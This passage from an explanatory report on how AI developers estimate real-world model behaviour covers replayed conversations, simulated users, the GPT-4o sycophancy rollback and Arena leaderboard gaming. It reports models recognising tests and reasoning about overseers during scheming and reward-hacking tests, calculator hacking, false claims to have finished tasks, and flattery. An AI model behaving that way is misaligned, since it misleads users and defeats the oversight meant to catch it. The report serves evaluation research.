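| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (a maths competition) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Ordinary tests are easy to spot because of their form. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py both came up in GPT-5.2's reasoning. Many of the real conversations that it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

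The metagaming figures are more worrying than the classifications. A model can tell that a maths competition is a test and still solve the problems normally, as the 1.46% for AIME suggests. A company most needs to trust the results of tests for scheming and reward hacking, but in those tests the model often reasoned about its overseers while deciding what to do, and the monitors more often flagged this reasoning as having influenced its decisions.

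Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem, at least for GPT-5.2. However, the check covered an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing prefixes from its own deployment. The team also checked whether transcripts looked like evaluations, not whether they looked like replays. A future model might learn to recognize replays from details such as an out-of-date search result, and a classifier that looks for signs of an evaluation wouldn't necessarily detect this.

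Metagaming is also visible only if the model writes out its reasoning. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less openly, which would weaken this check and some of the graders.

### Using public conversations instead

Everything above requires private logs, and OpenAI studied its own models with data that nobody else can inspect. The obvious substitute for outsiders is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

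Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations to forecast how often each model would misbehave. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given way 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a company to base a release on.

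Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the WildChat prediction is 10 cases in 100,000, the real number could easily be 1 or 100. The predictions are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replays at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations contained none.

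The conversations don't match current use well. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six misbehaviours as for the others. These six, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work, matter most when a model works with tools or on long tasks.

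The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with another in the same post. The eight misbehaviours that the pair class as misalignment had an average error factor of 3.6, and they include the six tool-related ones. If both statements are right, the six can't have averaged more than about 4.5, so the 37 must come from some other measure of error. The six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the direction of the result is probably right even if its size is unclear.

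Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error factor for the misalignment group rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty the error roughly tripled, presumably because a grader can hardly tell that a model is concealing uncertainty without seeing its reasoning.

Fifteen models from different companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's system that puts models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

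This is the same kind of evidence as AlpacaFarm's, but weaker, because no one had checked either ranking against how the other companies' models really behave. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, so it could have the same bias.

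### When the conversation continues

Deployment simulation generates only one reply to each conversation prefix. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. That is plausible for rates per reply, since the randomly chosen prefixes already include the later stages of long conversations.

The evidence is less reassuring about harm that builds up over a conversation. In a research post of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argues that people get harmful information out of a model by gradually escalating their requests. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic therefore recommends judging the whole conversation, and it fails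 a model that gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

The failure rate per reply can be very different from the failure rate per conversation. If a model fails in 1% of its replies, and failures are independent, about 9.6% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one failure. Real failures tend to cluster in certain conversations, which would make that share lower, but the per-reply rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

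Replaying logs can't reproduce such an escalation if the old model ended it early. If the old model refused the would-be scammer's third message and the user gave up, the logs contain no fourth message. In deployment, a new model that answered the third message would get a follow-up, but the replay can't test how it would respond.

Anthropic has a second language model write that follow-up. This simulated user responds to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the company also wants developers to check their AI graders against human experts. The simulated users need the same kind of check, since the result depends on how well they imitate people.

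Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made that comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which also found simulated users unreliable. The agent passes a task if it leaves the company's database in exactly the right state and its replies contain the required information.

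Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer, a role normally given to a language model, and compared their conversations with those of 31 simulators on the same tasks and with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one.

The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam, retells an exchange about returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed just those, then said they weren't sure which order it was, and the task took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29%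 and 15.3% of the human participants' messages.

A simulator that doesn't sound like a customer can still give roughly the right results. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured how far the agent's success with each simulator differed from its success with people. GPT-4o had one of the least human styles but the smallest gap among the main simulators, at 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap between different groups of people was 8.1 points. A team should therefore check a simulator's results directly instead of judging it by how human it sounds.

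The team tried to make the simulator more human by giving GPT-5 mini a new prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap in the agent's success rate widened from 18 to 29 points.

Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher marks than participants did for seeming human and for whether they would use it again. The benchmark's automatic pass/fail score was no better as a guide to satisfaction. Participants rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful and a third of the passed ones as failures or only partial successes.

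The human figures are also limited, because the participants were paid to play a role, mostly in English and in the United States, and none of them was returning a real purchase. People with their own money at stake might be less patient, which would lower the agent's success rate further.

A study by Liang Chen, which Tallam also describes, avoids this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave each simulator the conversation so far and compared its next message with the customer's actual reply. This reverses deployment simulation by replacing the user's message instead of the model's.

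The simulators imitated buyers fairly well but not the people who left without paying. Real non-buyers resisted the sales pitch in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers weighed up the offer almost twice as often as the real ones and tended to ask about the price, where a real customer would say "not now" and stop.

When Chen told the simulators that they could walk away, the overall bias shrank to about a fifth of its original size. But the simulated customers also resisted more in conversations where the real customer went on to buy. An evaluation that depends on which customers leave and when would still give the wrong answer.

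## What have human comparisons missed in released chat models?

A company can avoid the weaknesses of replayed conversations and simulated customers by first testing a new model with some of its real users. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Four days after the public release began, OpenAI started to withdraw the update because the model was flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, a behavior known as *sycophancy*.

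### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

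Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and a live test with a small number of users also gave positive results. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style.

No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. So the company had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' vague misgivings, and it released the update.

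The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people and also encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account OpenAI published on 29 April.

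### Why the live test missed it

The live test sampled the model's behaviour about as well as a test can, but the rating went wrong. The updated model wrote its own replies to current users in the real product, so nobody needed importance weights or simulated tools. Assuming that the small group resembled ChatGPT's other users, the contexts and outputs were both representative of deployment.

Suppose the tenant with the missing deposit wants to post the landlord's home address online. An agreeable reply calls this brave, and a frank one advises against it. We ask tenants how satisfied they are straight away, and again a month later. These are invented numbers:

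| Kind of reply | Satisfied at once | Satisfied a month later | Old model's share | New model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 40% |
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.8 | 90% | 60% |

Immediate satisfaction rises from 0.72 with the old model to 0.78 with the new one, but satisfaction a month later falls from 0.75 to 0.60. A live test that measures only immediate satisfaction would show an improvement. Adding a million users would make the 0.78 estimate more precise, but the company would still miss the later decline.

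OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In its first account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and says it did not fully allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the live test partly measured how well the model had learned to earn them. Neither account gives the number of users in the test, its length or the size of the improvement, so we can't tell whether a longer test with the same measures would have caught the problem.

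OpenAI admits that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. The stored prompts may therefore have missed some of the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

The expert testers probably had the least representative sample, but they were the only ones who noticed a problem. They could object to things that the rating forms didn't cover.

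OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the live test looks good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it collects, which is the change that most directly addresses the fault. This is hard because a tenant may not regret following advice until weeks later, and the regret may have little to do with any single reply.

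OpenAI made these plans within days of the withdrawal, so they aren't evidence that the new process works. By 2026 the company had also tested replaying old conversations as a check before release, using graders instead of users' approval.

### The Llama 4 model that nobody could download

On Chatbot Arena, visitors' votes can be perfectly sound and still be about the wrong model. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and gives each model a score on the Elo scale. (Its operator later called itself LMArena and then simply Arena.)

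When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score was for an "experimental chat version", according to Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. The version that anyone could download was a different model, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd once Arena had tested it.

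The site published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose replies were consistently longer than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The site's style control setting adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. With it on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. If those ranks are comparable with the 32nd place, the adjustment accounts for only a small part of the gap. The drop in rank probably overstates the drop in quality, though, because many models' scores were very close together, according to The Decoder.

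In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". No rule specifically forbade customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model.

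Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on outside services that were still adjusting their software. That could explain some poor results elsewhere, but not why the ranked model differed from the released one. When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

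### Picking the best of many variants

A ranking can mislead even if the developer releases exactly the model it tested. Suppose a developer privately submits ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly the error from 1,200 votes between evenly matched models.

Each score on its own is right on average, but the highest of ten is not, because the developer has picked the luckiest error. For normally distributed errors, the expected excess is

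c(n) × standard deviation of the error

where c(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Variants tested | c(n) | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

So the best-looking of the ten variants appears about 15 points too good, although the developer has improved nothing.

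*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was happening on a large scale. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected random comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for images. They found ten from Google and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers also work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

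The team tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. The scores differ by 17 points, and each has a margin of about 20. But a developer who may publish either score will publish the higher one, 1069, so noise is enough to let selection raise the published score.

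The more serious disagreement is over the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in a summary that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but its detailed simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replies that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points in that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters really like them.

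LMArena argues that finding a variant people prefer is a good thing, and that the lucky part of the score fades as new votes come in. If the winner of the ten-variant test above collects another 2,000 votes, its excess falls from about 15 points to 6 when the site pools them with the first 1,200, and disappears when the site counts only the new ones. But new votes don't remove a real advantage that comes from pleasing Arena's voters. If that advantage consists of emoticons and agreeable replies, the developer has repeated OpenAI's mistake on a public leaderboard.

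### Unequal sampling

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. On the busiest day for each company, its most-shown model took part in this share of all comparisons:

| Company | Highest daily share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% |
| Google | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

LMArena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. Uneven sampling doesn't have to bias the scores, because the operators can reweight the votes, as with any stratified sample.

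A company that runs its own model for LMArena sees every prompt the model receives, so hosting affects who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that an earlier version of the 8.9% figure left out open-weight models such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on that share.

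To test the effect of Arena data, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Its scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4%, and 65.9% respectively. A language model judged the ArenaHard replies, so, as LMArena points out, the results don't show how many points the model would gain with real voters. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve on Arena-style questions without getting better in general.

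Those questions are also skewed toward certain topics. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The site had also nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active. In a simulation with four models, the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Retiring one model at that point produced a different final ranking than keeping all four.

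### What Arena had changed by 2026

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has been retested. The policy left a gap by letting the company choose a system prompt for the test. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version, omits that permission.

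Arena has reduced the selection problem but not eliminated it. It marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it publishes a list of retired models. But companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

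Arena now also collects votes in the middle of conversations. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models, and it has counted these votes since May. The prompts tend to be longer and harder. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model by the same developer. Arena now corrects for both effects.

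In June 2026 Arena added a ranking of AI agents that relies on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, rather than on votes alone. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. Measures like these could catch problems that voters don't notice, but they need checking too. Arena's first score for how well an agent takes correction measured only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so agents had more chances to earn credit if they made more mistakes and earned none if they got everything right. On 30 September Arena changed the score to count every turn it can judge.
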